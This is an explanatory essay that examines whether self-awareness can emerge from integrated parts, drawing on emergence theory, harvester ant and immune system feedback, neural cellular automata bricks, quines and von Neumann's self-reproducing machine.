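# Whether self-awareness can emerge from integrated parts that know the system as a whole

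## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A human brain consists of billions of neurons, and no single neuron directs the others, yet a person has one point of view and knows a good deal about herself. One family of theories explains this by treating the mind as emergent, meaning that it arises when many small components interact with one another and with an environment. None of the components needs a mind of its own. A more specific claim, which builds on these theories, is that such a system becomes self-aware when information about the whole system reaches the parts and guides what they do.

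An ant colony illustrates the idea. Suppose no ant is in charge and each ant acts only on what it meets, such as a scent, a crumb or another ant. Suppose too that when food runs short, ants in the nest meet fewer returning foragers than usual, and more of them then stay at home. Information about the colony's global state (how foraging is going for the colony as a whole) has then reached individual ants and changed what they do, even though no ant has counted the colony. According to the claim, enough of this process, suitably organised, makes a system self-aware.

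That last step raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether self-awareness can arise this way at all, or whether any amount of such feedback would produce only a well-regulated colony. The second is whether a system needs self-awareness in order to function. The colony might do just as well if every ant followed a fixed rule and nothing in the nest tracked the whole. The third is whether the account explains anything, since someone could accept everything above and still object that "it emerges" only labels what needed explaining.

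### Three things called self-awareness

Much of the trouble comes from the word "self-awareness", which people use for at least three different things.

*Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Brun and colleagues, describes programs that assess their own behaviour in their current surroundings and adapt when something needs to change. Those with a central controller often work from a self-model, which is an explicit internal representation of the program and its goals. A program like this has systemic self-knowledge, meaning that it holds information about its own global state and uses that information to control its parts. Researchers who study decentralised biological systems sometimes mean little more than this by "self-awareness". Software that keeps a large website running could fit this description without thinking "I am overloaded" or feeling anything when it is overloaded.

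Thinking "I am overloaded" would be first-person self-awareness, which is knowing of oneself as oneself. It is easy to have information about oneself without it. For example, a patient who is groggy after an operation reads on a chart that the patient in bed 4 is allergic to penicillin. She is in bed 4, but she has forgotten which bed is hers. She now has a true belief about herself without knowing that it is about her, so she says nothing when the nurse arrives with penicillin. Once she realises "that's me", she objects. She has learned no new medical fact in between, so what changed was not the amount of information she had about her own body.

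The website software doesn't have to make that discovery, because its engineers connected the monitor to the right machines. One could argue that this wiring is a primitive kind of first-person knowledge, or that it shows how far the program is from having any. Either way, having a detailed self-model is different from knowing that the model is of oneself.

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is a separate concept. A system has it when there is something it is like to be that system. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) gives the examples of seeing deep blue and hearing middle C. He thinks ordinary science will explain much of what people call consciousness. For instance, explaining how a creature can report on its internal states means specifying the mechanism that retrieves information about them and makes it available for speech, and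 explaining how it integrates information means specifying the mechanism that brings the information together for later use. Systemic self-knowledge looks like a problem of this kind. For Chalmers, the remaining question is why any of this processing should come with an inner life, and a description of the mechanism does not seem to answer it.

The software example shows only that one can describe systemic self-knowledge completely without mentioning the other two. It does not show that the three are distinct wherever they occur. A philosopher who thinks that the right kind of self-monitoring is identical to experience can reply that the website has the wrong kind, though she then has to say what the right kind would be. Experience may also occur without any thought of oneself, since an animal in pain plausibly has experience whether or not it thinks of itself.

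### Weak and strong emergence

"Emergence" is about as hard to define as "self-awareness". In its general sense it combines dependence and autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* illustrates with a tornado. A tornado depends at every moment on the dust and air that compose it. It is also autonomous, in that no particular speck of dust is essential to it and a person can understand tornadoes quite well without knowing particle physics.

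The idea took its modern form in Britain. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill noted that when two forces act on a particle, their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. Chemistry does not seem to work like that. Sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid produce salt and water, neither of which resembles the sum of the effects of an acid and a base. Mill thought that living bodies were like the chemical case. Samuel Alexander (1920) held that a mental process is a neural process of a certain complexity, but one with a new quality, which the investigator must accept with "natural piety" because it "admits no explanation". C. D. Broad (1925) stated the idea most precisely. Suppose parts A, B and C stand in an arrangement R. The whole R(A, B, C) has an emergent property if nobody could deduce that property, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation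 and in other wholes. The parts and their arrangement still determine the property, since every whole built that way has it. But the law connecting them to the property is a basic one, and we can discover it only by observing an actual instance.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads them, Mill and Broad believed that emergent wholes bring new causal influences into the world, beyond those of physics, while Alexander did not. He accepted that a calculator of unlimited power could predict from physics where all the matter would go, and denied only that it could predict the new qualities. The emergentist movement lost ground soon after Broad's book, when quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between levels that it had relied on.

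Broad's notion is now called strong emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. One of his examples is a colour-blind scientist who knows every physical fact about brains but cannot deduce what it is like to see red. On this view, brain states and conscious states would go together reliably, but only because additional fundamental laws link them, much as Broad supposed.

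Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defends a more modest notion of emergence, which he takes from the scientific study of complex systems. In a system of many small parts, a rule $D$ fixes each part's next state, usually from the states of its neighbours. To derive a large-scale property $P$ by simulation, one applies $D$ to the initial states $C_0$ to get $C_1$, repeats this up to $C_t$, and checks whether $C_t$ has $P$. For Bedau, $P$ is weakly emergent if it can be derived from $D$ and the external conditions, but only by simulation. In a closed deterministic system, the external conditions are just the starting state.

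His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square block of four living cells, which never changes. But the R pentomino, a connected group of five cells, spreads irregularly and throws off "gliders", small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits inside a region of 51 by 109 cells.

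Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that this particular case lacks a shortcut. But one can build a universal computer out of Life patterns, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern in Life, whether it will ever stabilise.

Chalmers also uses Life to illustrate weak emergence, but he defines a weakly emergent phenomenon as one that is unexpected given the principles of the lower level. That makes emergence depend partly on the observer. On Bedau's definition, by contrast, even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to go through the steps. Bedau's definition seems better for talking about minds, since a mind presumably does not stop being emergent when people stop being surprised by it.

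The definition of weak emergence, however, is very easy to satisfy. Bedau accepts that a knife's capacity to slice bread may well be weakly emergent from its molecules, and he calls weak emergence the rule rather than the exception. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would also require the large-scale states to be algorithmically compressible, which means roughly that some description of them is shorter than a full list of the details. This would exclude behaviour that is unpredictable only because it has no pattern. Many things would still qualify, so learning that self-awareness is weakly emergent tells us little about self-awareness in particular.

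Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and, worse, of no evident use to science. He is criticizing the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version, in which the whole has an irreducible downward influence on its own parts. Chalmers's definition does not include that influence. Chalmers treats new qualities and new causal powers as separate possibilities and is confident only about the qualities, so Bedau's complaint about magical powers does not straightforwardly apply to his definition. According to Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, but strong emergence is not.

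So "self-awareness emerges from the parts" can be a fairly safe claim or a very bold one. If it means that systemic self-knowledge is weakly emergent, the imagined ant colony already comes close to an example. If it means that experience emerges, then either Chalmers is right and the world contains extra fundamental laws, or he is wrong and someone needs to explain how experience could be deduced from facts about the parts. Bedau does not promise such an explanation, and he writes that even good evidence that consciousness is weakly emergent would not immediately dissolve all of the philosophical puzzles about it.

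### Mindless agents and enacted worlds

The best-known modern account of a mind built from parts is *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky. Minsky calls the parts "agents", and each does something simple that needs no thought. When a person walks about a room holding a cup of tea and chatting, grasping agents keep hold of the cup, balancing agents keep the tea level, and moving agents bring it to the lips. Each agent does only its own job, and together they enable the person to drink the tea.

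In this kind of explanation, Minsky requires the theorist to replace any agent that turns out to do something complicated with a society of simpler agents. Otherwise, the theory resembles the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside. His example is Builder, an agent in a child's mind that makes towers out of blocks by calling on other agents, such as Find and Get. Seen from outside as a working whole, which Minsky calls an "agency", Builder seems to know how to build towers, but as an agent it "cannot know anything at all" because inside it is just a few switches that turn one another on and off.

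The enactive approach, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), emphasizes interaction with an environment. The book's chapter *Selfless Minds* discusses Minsky's society of mind and treats it as something of a middle way between rival schools of cognitive science. Varela, Thompson and Rosch went further from the mainstream than Minsky did. They define cognition as a history of "structural coupling that brings forth a world", meaning the continuing mutual adjustment of a creature and its surroundings, through which a world comes about. Thompson (2025) explains in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* that a mind and its world come about together, through action, and that neither exists in finished form beforehand.

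Thompson illustrates this with the perception of a straight line. The stimulation the eyes receive stays the same as they move along a straight line but changes as they move along a curve. What counts as straight for a perceiver therefore depends on a pattern that includes the perceiver's own movements. He also cites experiments by Mark Wexler in which people judged depth and shape differently when they produced the visual change by moving than when someone moved them in the same way. These experiments are decent evidence that action affects what people perceive, but much weaker evidence for the larger thesis that there could be no mind without such interaction.

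Enactivists also have their own account of what makes a creature one thing. Varela (1997) locates an organism's identity in a circular network of processes whose main effect is to produce that same network, and he says global coherence arises from it without a "central controller". The boundary of such a network can move. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* describes insects and spiders that breathe under water by trapping air bubbles in the hair on their abdomens. While the animal is submerged, the bubble works as an external gill and belongs to the network that keeps the animal alive. This is a problem for the idea that the parts have information about "the whole system", because it may not be obvious which whole that is. The original enactivists would also object to the mention of information, because they deny that minds work by processing it.

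Neither version requires the parts to know anything about the whole. Minsky's agents manage the teacup because they can rely on one another, and Varela's network holds together without any of its processes keeping track of the whole. Minsky lists how agents could be conscious or self-aware as a separate question, one of many that a theory of mind has to answer. In Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*, he also asks how a brain comes to "make a model of itself as a being in a world", which he singles out as the most important of several questions. Requiring the parts to know the whole therefore adds a condition beyond the emergence of mind, and that condition needs its own defence.

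It also fits poorly with Minsky's rule, because a part that understood the whole system would be about as clever as the system, and the theorist would have to break that part into simpler ones. The condition is easier to defend if "know" means only what it meant for the ants, that the part receives and responds to a signal that varies with the global state, which even a switch can do.

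## How parts without a centre gain information about the whole

*Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems* (Mitchell, 2005) defines self-awareness as information about a system's global state that feeds back to control the system's low-level components. This is the same thing as systemic self-knowledge, and Mitchell, a computer scientist, thinks brains, ant colonies and immune systems all have it. In the brain, for example, an overall response such as "What I'm seeing looks like trouble" can turn the head and move the eyes to get a better look.

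The definition does not specify how a component in contact with only a few others gets information about the whole. It can sample, responding to the few it meets as though they were typical of the rest. Components can also pass messages, relaying what they receive so that information about distant components arrives after several steps. Ants and immune cells seem to rely largely on sampling. Engineers use message passing, which can give exact answers, in systems of identical modules.

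### Ants that respond to whom they meet

Mitchell's main example comes from the biologist Deborah Gordon's decades of research on red harvester ants, which eat seeds and live in the deserts of the southwestern United States. The workers divide themselves among foraging, nest maintenance, patrolling and sorting refuse. More ants do maintenance after a slight disturbance to the nest, and more forage when there is plenty of good food nearby. No ant assigns these jobs. An idle ant that meets many maintenance workers going in and out becomes more likely to join them, and a maintenance worker that meets many foragers carrying seeds becomes more likely to go foraging.

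Ants recognise one another's jobs by smell. Their bodies have a greasy coating whose chemistry changes in the desert sun, so an ant that works outside smells different from one that stays in the nest. In Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*, Gordon describes how she and Michael Greene coated small glass beads with extracts from ants that did particular tasks and put the beads into nests. When they changed how often the ants met the beads, the colony's behaviour changed. The beads had only the ants' smell in common with real ants, so this is good evidence that the ants respond to the rate of contact itself.

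Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013), in *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*, later tested imitation ants that smelled of food, of foragers or of both, and only the combination stimulated foraging. An ant waiting in the nest therefore responds to foragers that have found food. This cue is useful because each forager searches until it finds a seed, and so returns sooner when food is plentiful.

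The response also depends on humidity. Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, changed the rate at which foragers returned in 94 trials with 17 colonies. Returning foragers had a larger effect on humid days, when an ant loses less water outside the nest. Some colonies also foraged more than others, and these differences persisted from year to year.

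According to Gordon's *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity* (2025), most of the meetings that matter take place in a chamber just inside the nest entrance. She reviews earlier removal experiments in which foragers would wait there for three minutes without any ants returning, but tended to go deeper into the nest after eight. In the morning, the safe return of 10 to 30 patrollers is often enough to send out hundreds of foragers.

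These experiments strongly support Mitchell's account of whether an ant goes out to forage, but they provide less evidence about how ants move among all four jobs. Not all harvester ants adjust so readily. When a colony of the Florida species loses half its foragers, younger ants do not start foraging early to replace them, and larvae die as a result.

Mitchell's other ant example is foraging by scent trails. Many species do this, but *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* notes that red harvester foragers do not. An ant that finds food lays a trail on its way home, and others tend to follow it and strengthen it if they find food too. Unused trails fade. The trails at any moment are thus a fair map of the food that the foragers have found, although no ant has the map. But this map covers only the colony's surroundings, and a system could map its surroundings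 very well without having any information about itself.

### How good an ant's estimate can be

In one experiment, Gordon placed toothpicks around ant nests. More ants took up maintenance to help remove them, and this increase was more reliable in older colonies than in younger ones. This was puzzling because the individual ants were the same age in both, and ants presumably cannot pass on complicated information about their work to their offspring. According to Mitchell, Gordon's explanation is that older colonies are larger, so an ant that relies on its own encounters with other ants gets better statistics about what the others are doing.

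How good are those statistics? Suppose 20% of the ants are foraging, and an ant estimates this share from $n$ random, independent meetings. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n}}.$$

After 10 meetings it is about 13 percentage points, which is hardly better than a guess. After 100 meetings it is 4 points.

The number of ants in the colony does not appear in this formula. Ten random meetings are about as informative in a mature colony of 10,000 workers as in a two-year-old colony of 2,000 (Gordon's figures). A larger colony therefore helps an ant only if the ant meets more others before it acts. This may well happen, since all the nests whose entrances Gordon excavated had a single entrance chamber, whatever the colony's size, and more ants pass through it in a large colony. Older colonies also had more entrances leading to that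 chamber, an average of 1.7 against 1.3 in younger ones. Gordon suggests that several narrow tunnels may make encounter rates less variable than one wide tunnel, but says the effect still needs measuring.

The toothpick result could also occur without the ants in older colonies being better informed. Suppose the toothpicks give every ant a 1% chance of switching to maintenance, independently of the others. In a colony of 2,000, about 20 ants will switch, give or take 4 or 5, so the response varies by about 22% of its average size. In a colony of 10,000, about 100 will switch, give or take 10, so the response varies by about 10%. The larger colony would look more reliable just because it has more ants. The experiment is consistent with Gordon's explanation, but establishing it would require counting meetings per ant in colonies of different sizes.

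The same averaging explains how badly informed ants can add up to a well-regulated colony. Mitchell points out that ants act on thresholds. Imagine that an ant takes up foraging if at least four of the last ten ants it met were foragers. When 20% of the colony is foraging, about 12% of ants will have met that many by chance. When 40% is foraging, about 62% will have. You could not learn much about the colony by watching one ant, but among 1,000 ants the difference between roughly 120 and 620 recruits would be unmistakable. (Whether the colony then counts as knowing anything is a separate problem.)

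Real meetings between ants are not random. An ant waiting in the entrance chamber meets mostly other ants that work outside, so it has no fair sample of the colony. It can detect the rate at which foragers return, but it cannot tell from that rate whether many foragers are struggling to find food or fewer are finding it easily. If 1,000 foragers are out and each trip takes 20 minutes, 50 return per minute. The rate is the same if 500 are out and each trip takes 10 minutes.

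### Immune cells and the state of the body

Mitchell's other main example is the immune system, where trillions of white blood cells called lymphocytes circulate without anything directing them. Each lymphocyte has receptors of one partly random shape, and the body makes about ten million new lymphocytes a day, so almost any invading microbe will eventually meet one that fits it at least roughly. If enough of a lymphocyte's receptors bind strongly, and other lymphocytes supply a go-ahead signal, it becomes active and releases antibodies. It then divides rapidly, with many mutations. Descendants that bind poorly die and those that bind best leave the most offspring, so over days or weeks the population fits the invader more closely.

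This process, affinity maturation, is well established, but it tracks only the microbe. To be self-aware in Mitchell's sense, the immune system would need information about its own state, and for this she relies on a proposal by the theorist Lee Segel.

Segel started from the fact that an immune response can damage the body it protects, for example through inflammation. He hypothesised that specialised molecules signal harm from microbes, success in killing them, and harm from the immune response itself. The first two signals would increase immune activity nearby, and the third would reduce it. The signals would do this by changing the local concentrations of cytokines, the chemicals through which immune cells influence one another. Each cell would respond to the concentrations around it. Segel called the overall effect "diffuse feedback".

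Some of this was already known when Mitchell wrote. All immune cells have receptors for cytokines, which form a signalling network. Inflamed tissue produces trisulfated disaccharides, which dampen the immune response around them, so they are a plausible candidate for the self-harm signal. But nobody had definitively identified the set of signals that Segel proposed. The part of the immune example about microbes is therefore solid, but the part about the immune system itself was largely a hypothesis.

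Immunologists have since described in detail at least one feedback loop of the general type Segel had in mind. Active helper T cells release a cytokine called interleukin-2. Regulatory T cells, which make hardly any of it themselves, take it up and restrain the other cells, so a stronger response brings more restraint. This supports the idea that immune cells react to a local measure of the immune system's own activity. It does not confirm Segel's scheme, because the amount of interleukin-2 depends on how active certain cells are and does not directly indicate whether they are succeeding or doing damage.

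Mitchell draws four principles from the two examples:

- Global information takes the form of statistics and changing patterns across the components, which respond to local samples of it.
- Randomness is essential, because a fairly small number of simple components has to explore a vast range of possibilities with little advance knowledge.
- The components explore many possibilities at once in small steps, and the promising ones get more resources while some exploration of the others continues.
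- Undirected exploration and action guided by earlier discoveries go on together, with the balance shifting towards the latter as information comes in.

Only the principle about statistics has much to do with self-knowledge. The other three describe how to search well, and a colony could follow all three while learning only about food. A year later, in the review *Complex systems*, Mitchell (2006) presents the same four as principles of "adaptive information processing". She adds a third example, the chemistry of a living cell, where a surplus of some product often inhibits the first step of the process that makes it. She still expects the principles to apply to self-awareness, but evidently one can state them without mentioning it.

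### Counting by passing messages

Ants can also learn about events they were never near. *Information Collection and Spread by Networks of Patrolling Ants* (Adler and Gordon, 1992) models patrollers that follow independent paths and exchange signals when they meet, which lets news of an event spread through the network. Parts that are reliable and stay in place can use the same kind of exchange to work out some facts about the whole exactly.

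In a line of $N$ identical modules, each module communicates only with the modules next to it and can detect whether it has a neighbour on each side. The leftmost module sends the number 1 to the right. Every other module adds 1 to the count it receives from the left and passes the result to the right. Counts travel from right to left in the same way. In a line of five, the middle module receives a 2 from each side after two rounds, adds 1 for itself, and gets 5.

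In general, module $i$ receives $i-1$ from the left after $i-1$ rounds and $N-i$ from the right after $N-i$ rounds. It then computes

$$(i-1) + 1 + (N-i) = N.$$

The modules at the ends take the longest, $N-1$ rounds. No procedure could be faster for them, because a message from the far end needs $N-1$ steps to arrive.

Every module now has the right total, although none has communicated with more than two others. But this depends on the communication working. If the fourth module in the line of five stops communicating, and the third treats it as missing, the first three will arrive at a total of three. Each module also needs enough memory to store the total, so one that can store only a single digit will fail in a line of ten.

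If the modules form a ring instead, they may be unable to count themselves. Suppose three identical modules stand in a ring, start in the same state and follow the same deterministic rule. In each round they all send and receive the same messages and change in the same way, so they remain identical. In a ring of six such modules, each one receives exactly what a module in the smaller ring receives, so its state matches at every step. If the modules ever output "three" in the ring of three, they will also output "three" in the ring of six, however much they communicate. Dana Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, proved a much more general result of this kind for networks whose parts all have the same view of their surroundings.

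The line avoids this problem because its ends differ from its middle. A ring can avoid it if one module differs from the rest, since that module can start a count and wait for it to come back. The modules could also each pick a random number from 0 to 999 and pass the numbers round the ring. A ring of six would then look like a ring of three only if every number matched the one three places further on, which has a probability of one in a billion. Mitchell values randomness because it helps a system explore, but here it makes identical parts distinguishable.

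Some local rules let a system classify its overall state without any part counting. Mitchell's review describes a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that should all become 1 if most started as 1, and 0 otherwise. Each cell responds only to a small neighbourhood. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-performing rules, produced a rule that often succeeds. Patches with many 1s first become solid 1s, and patches with many 0s become solid 0s. A checkerboard pattern then spreads from some of the boundaries between patches, while other boundaries stay in place. The pattern crosses a smaller patch sooner and cuts it off, while the larger patch keeps growing. This amounts to comparing the sizes of regions much wider than any cell's neighbourhood. Mitchell and her colleagues could trace the rule's mistakes to the way these moving boundaries interact.

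### Bricks that classify their own shape

Researchers can now train local rules like this with the methods they use for neural networks. In a neural cellular automaton, every cell contains a list of numbers and runs the same small neural network. The network uses the cell's numbers and those of its neighbours to slightly change the cell's numbers. Training adjusts the network until the cells together produce the desired result.

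Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, studied a version that grows from one cell into a picture of a lizard with about 500 living cells. If the researchers wipe out part of the lizard, it grows back. Each cell takes input only from its neighbours, but the states of cells much further apart were correlated. Recovery also became significantly worse when the researchers suppressed small changes in cells beyond a certain distance from the damage, so distant cells seem to contribute to the repair.

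Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, built a physical system of this kind. Their bricks are cubes with a microcontroller, a coloured light and an electrical connector on each face. They stack into a plane, chair, car, table, house, guitar or boat, and each brick has to indicate which shape it belongs to. No brick receives its position or a picture of the whole object.

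Each brick's state consists of 28 numbers. One indicates whether the cell is alive, 20 serve as memory, and seven are scores for the possible shapes. The memory numbers have no meaning assigned in advance, so training can use them for whatever helps. In each cycle, a brick exchanges its state with up to six neighbours. The shared network converts what it receives into 84 intermediate values, and then into changes to every number in the state except the one that marks the cell as alive. The light shows the resulting classification.

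The physical bricks run identical code and update deterministically, but they don't have the same problem as the modules in the ring. A face without a neighbour supplies zeros (apart from one constant), so a brick on the surface differs from one inside. The network can also treat the six faces differently, which gives all the bricks a common set of directions from the start.

Moreno and colleagues trained the automaton on 487 shapes from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models, reduced to at most 15 cells in each direction. They ran the automaton for 60 to 120 steps, compared every occupied cell's answer with the correct label, and adjusted the network accordingly. In simulation, the cells reached an overall accuracy of 98.97%. Accuracy was at least 96.98% for every class except houses, where it was 85.04%. Only six of the 487 shapes were houses, compared with 125 tables.

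These were the same shapes the researchers had used for training. The result therefore shows that purely local communication can be enough to classify large and varied objects, but it doesn't measure how well the bricks would classify new ones.

The researchers then put the trained network into real bricks and built a plane, a guitar, a boat and a table, ranging from 26 bricks for the guitar to 197 for the table. They ran each shape three times, and in all 12 runs every brick settled on the right answer. In the runs they illustrate, this took at most 23 cycles, or about 70 seconds. That is fairly quick for such a system, because information moves only one brick per cycle and so needs 14 cycles to travel along a row of 15.

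For a test of generalisation, they made four shapes that the network had not encountered in training:

| New shape | Classification |
|---|---|
| Table with parts removed and five short legs in random places | Table |
| Boat with its bridge moved off centre | Boat |
| Smaller plane | Plane |
| Smaller table | Chair |

Three correct answers out of four is encouraging, but four shapes are too few to show how far the ability extends. Moreno and colleagues suggest that a smaller object has too few bricks to show the distinguishing details, which may explain the mistake with the small table. Tables and chairs were also hard to tell apart during normal operation. In one chair, the bricks in the seat and backrest first answered "table". A pattern in one of the memory numbers then spread from the backrest, and the other bricks gradually changed their answer to "chair".

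The researchers also disabled 5%, 10% or 15% of the bricks at random. The plane and the boat performed well even at 15%, but the guitar was much more fragile. Its neck is so narrow that one failed brick there can stop the two ends from exchanging information. Having the same network in every brick could not make up for the guitar's fewer routes around a failure.

### What the bricks found out for themselves

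People supplied the category "guitar" and labelled the shapes, and the training procedure compared all of the cells' answers with those labels. The finished system has no central controller, but the process that produced its rule had access to the whole shape and the right answer. The categories are also fixed, so if someone arranged the bricks into a sphere, the scores would still cover only the original seven categories.

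The bricks do gain information about the object they form. When the researchers built a guitar and switched on the power, nobody entered the word "guitar" into the bricks. Training had supplied the categories and a way of applying them, but the bricks had to communicate with one another to determine which category this object belonged to. People also get most of their categories from others, and a child who learned the word "guitar" from her parents can still find out for herself that there is one in the cupboard.

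A better objection is that the bricks barely use the information they gain. Each brick's scores influence its neighbours' later scores and determine the colour of its own light, but the object otherwise behaves the same whether it is a guitar or some other shape. Mitchell's definition requires the information to control the components' actions, and changing the colour of a light is a very minor action.

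In another experiment, which comes closer to control, Moreno and colleagues trained simulated cells to report the direction in which a neighbour was missing, with over 90% accuracy. They then started from a few cells and added new ones wherever the existing cells indicated damage. With the largest memory they tested, the regrown object matched its target with a score of at least 0.91 for five of the seven classes, but only 0.67 for guitars and 0.64 for houses. Information about the object guided its growth, but in this version the researchers supplied the target shape, so the cells did not have to determine what they were part of. Neither experiment has parts that identify the object they form and then use that information to maintain it.

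With ants, the information also matters to the colony's survival. Gordon reports in the Scientific American article that colonies that reduced foraging on hot, dry days were more likely to have offspring colonies than those that foraged steadily. Natural selection can favour a useful response to meetings between ants without anyone labelling the right answer. In the brick experiments, the cells succeeded if they agreed with a person's label or matched a person's design. Having information about oneself therefore seems different from having a use for it, although even the ants' use of it may require nothing we would ordinarily call awareness.

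### Self-awareness or self-regulation

Mitchell anticipates this complaint. She writes that a devil's advocate might prefer the phrase "self-regulation via multiple feedback systems", since ant colonies and immune systems are not conscious in the way the brain is. She agrees that they probably aren't, but asks the devil's advocate to specify what, if anything, the brain's self-awareness involves beyond information that feeds back to control the parts. She adds that it is unclear where the "self" is in an ant colony, but no clearer where it is in a brain.

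This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks it is enough to point out that ants are only ants. But it is easier to answer than it looks, because very simple devices satisfy Mitchell's definition. Suppose a large hall has twenty radiators, each with a valve that responds to the temperature of the air around it. That temperature depends on what all the radiators are doing, so information about the state of the whole heating system reaches each valve and controls it. By Mitchell's definition, the heating system has some self-awareness. She could accept this, since she says only that ants and immune systems have "some degree" of it. But the devil's advocate can accept it too, and still think that almost everything interesting about human self-awareness remains unexplained.

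Mitchell's own work with computers suggests that systems that satisfy her definition may differ in how explicitly they represent what they are doing. She and Douglas Hofstadter developed Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what is the analogous change to iijjkk?" Copycat monitors its progress through a quantity called its temperature, which affects how it continues. Mitchell describes a later program, Metacat, as having a more explicit and sophisticated form of self-watching.

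An ant in the entrance chamber is near the bottom of that scale. The rate at which it meets foragers varies with the state of the colony, but the ant need not have any description of the colony, let alone one that includes the ant itself. People have descriptions of themselves, including their own thinking. If this is what the brain adds, then some part of the brain, or group of parts, must contain a description of a system to which it belongs.

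## How a part can describe the whole that contains it

The American philosopher Josiah Royce (1899), in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, imagined levelling a piece of English ground and drawing a perfect map of England on it. The map must show every marking on the surface of England, including itself, so it must contain a smaller map, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on. An observer who found a map with no map inside it would know that the mapmaker had failed.

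England is roughly 600 kilometres long. At a scale of 1 to 1,000, the map would be 600 metres long, the map inside it 60 centimetres, and the next one 0.6 millimetres. The fifth map would be about a few atoms long, and nothing would be small enough to draw its details.

Royce knew that nobody could make such a map. It interested him because one simple plan required an endless series, which he connected with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity. A collection is infinite if you can pair all its members, one to one, with only some of them. You can pair the whole numbers with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on), but you can't pair ten coins with seven of them. A brain has a finite number of neurons, so it cannot contain a neuron-for-neuron copy of itself. Royce thought that a Self in its complete expression would be infinite in Dedekind's sense, though he granted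 that our mental life from instant to instant is not.

But most descriptions, unlike Royce's map, don't need a separate mark for every detail. "A field of 1,000 identical tulips" describes a thousand flowers in six words. Even the endless series of maps has a short description: "Draw England, then repeat the whole drawing at a thousandth of the size where the map lies." So a part may have enough room to describe the whole. But the description is also part of what it describes, so it still seems to need a description of itself.

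### Descriptions that include themselves

A computer program can't print its own text just by putting all of that text in quotation marks after a "print" command. The quoted text would have to include the print command and the quotation marks, so it would need another quotation inside it, and Royce's regress would begin again.

The solution is to use the same text twice. Here is a version in English:

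> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows this instruction writes the quoted words first without quotation marks and then with them. She has then written the entire instruction, even though the quoted words don't include a quotation of themselves.

Programmers call a program that does this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. One in the language Python has two lines:

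```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line puts a quoted copy of the template into the gap and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. The program needs a computer that can run Python, but its text describes neither the computer nor the language.

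The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in the late 1940s to design a machine that could build a copy of itself. His machine has three working parts. A builder, $A$, constructs whatever a description specifies. A copier, $B$, duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller, $C$, operates the other two. If $D(X)$ is a description of $X$, the complete machine is

$$A + B + C + D(A + B + C).$$

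It reproduces in three steps:

1. $A$ follows the description as instructions and builds a new $A + B + C$.
2. $B$ copies the description, treating it only as data.
3. $C$ puts the copy into the new machine.

The offspring is identical to the parent. The description covers $A$, $B$ and $C$ but doesn't need to include itself, because $B$ can copy it without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, following its instructions to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

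*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* points out that this arrangement has a drawback, because every new capability takes up space twice, in the working machinery and in the description. But changing the description alone is enough to introduce the capability. If the description becomes $D(A + B + C + M)$, where $M$ is some extra device, the next machine will have $M$ and pass it on.

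Stephen Kleene had already proved a general result about self-description in 1938, which logicians call his second recursion theorem. Let $\varphi_e(y)$ be the output of the program with text $e$ when its input is $y$. Let $g(x, y)$ be anything that a computer can calculate from a program's text $x$ and an input $y$. Then there is a program $e$ such that, for every $y$,

$$\varphi_e(y) = g(e, y).$$

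(If the calculation on one side never finishes, neither does the other.) This means that if a computer can calculate something from the text of a program, some program can calculate it from its own text. For example, $e$ prints its own text if $g$ returns $x$, and prints its own length if $g$ counts the characters in $x$.

The proof resembles the quine. Let $s(x)$ be the text of a program that takes an input $y$ and runs program $x$ on the pair $(x, y)$. Writing $s(x)$ is easy, since it only means inserting $x$ into a template. Now let $p$ be a program that calculates $g(s(x), y)$ from $x$ and $y$, and choose $e = s(p)$. Then

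$$\varphi_e(y) = \varphi_p(p, y) = g(s(p), y) = g(e, y).$$

The text $p$ appears once as a program to run and once as data, like the description in von Neumann's machine.

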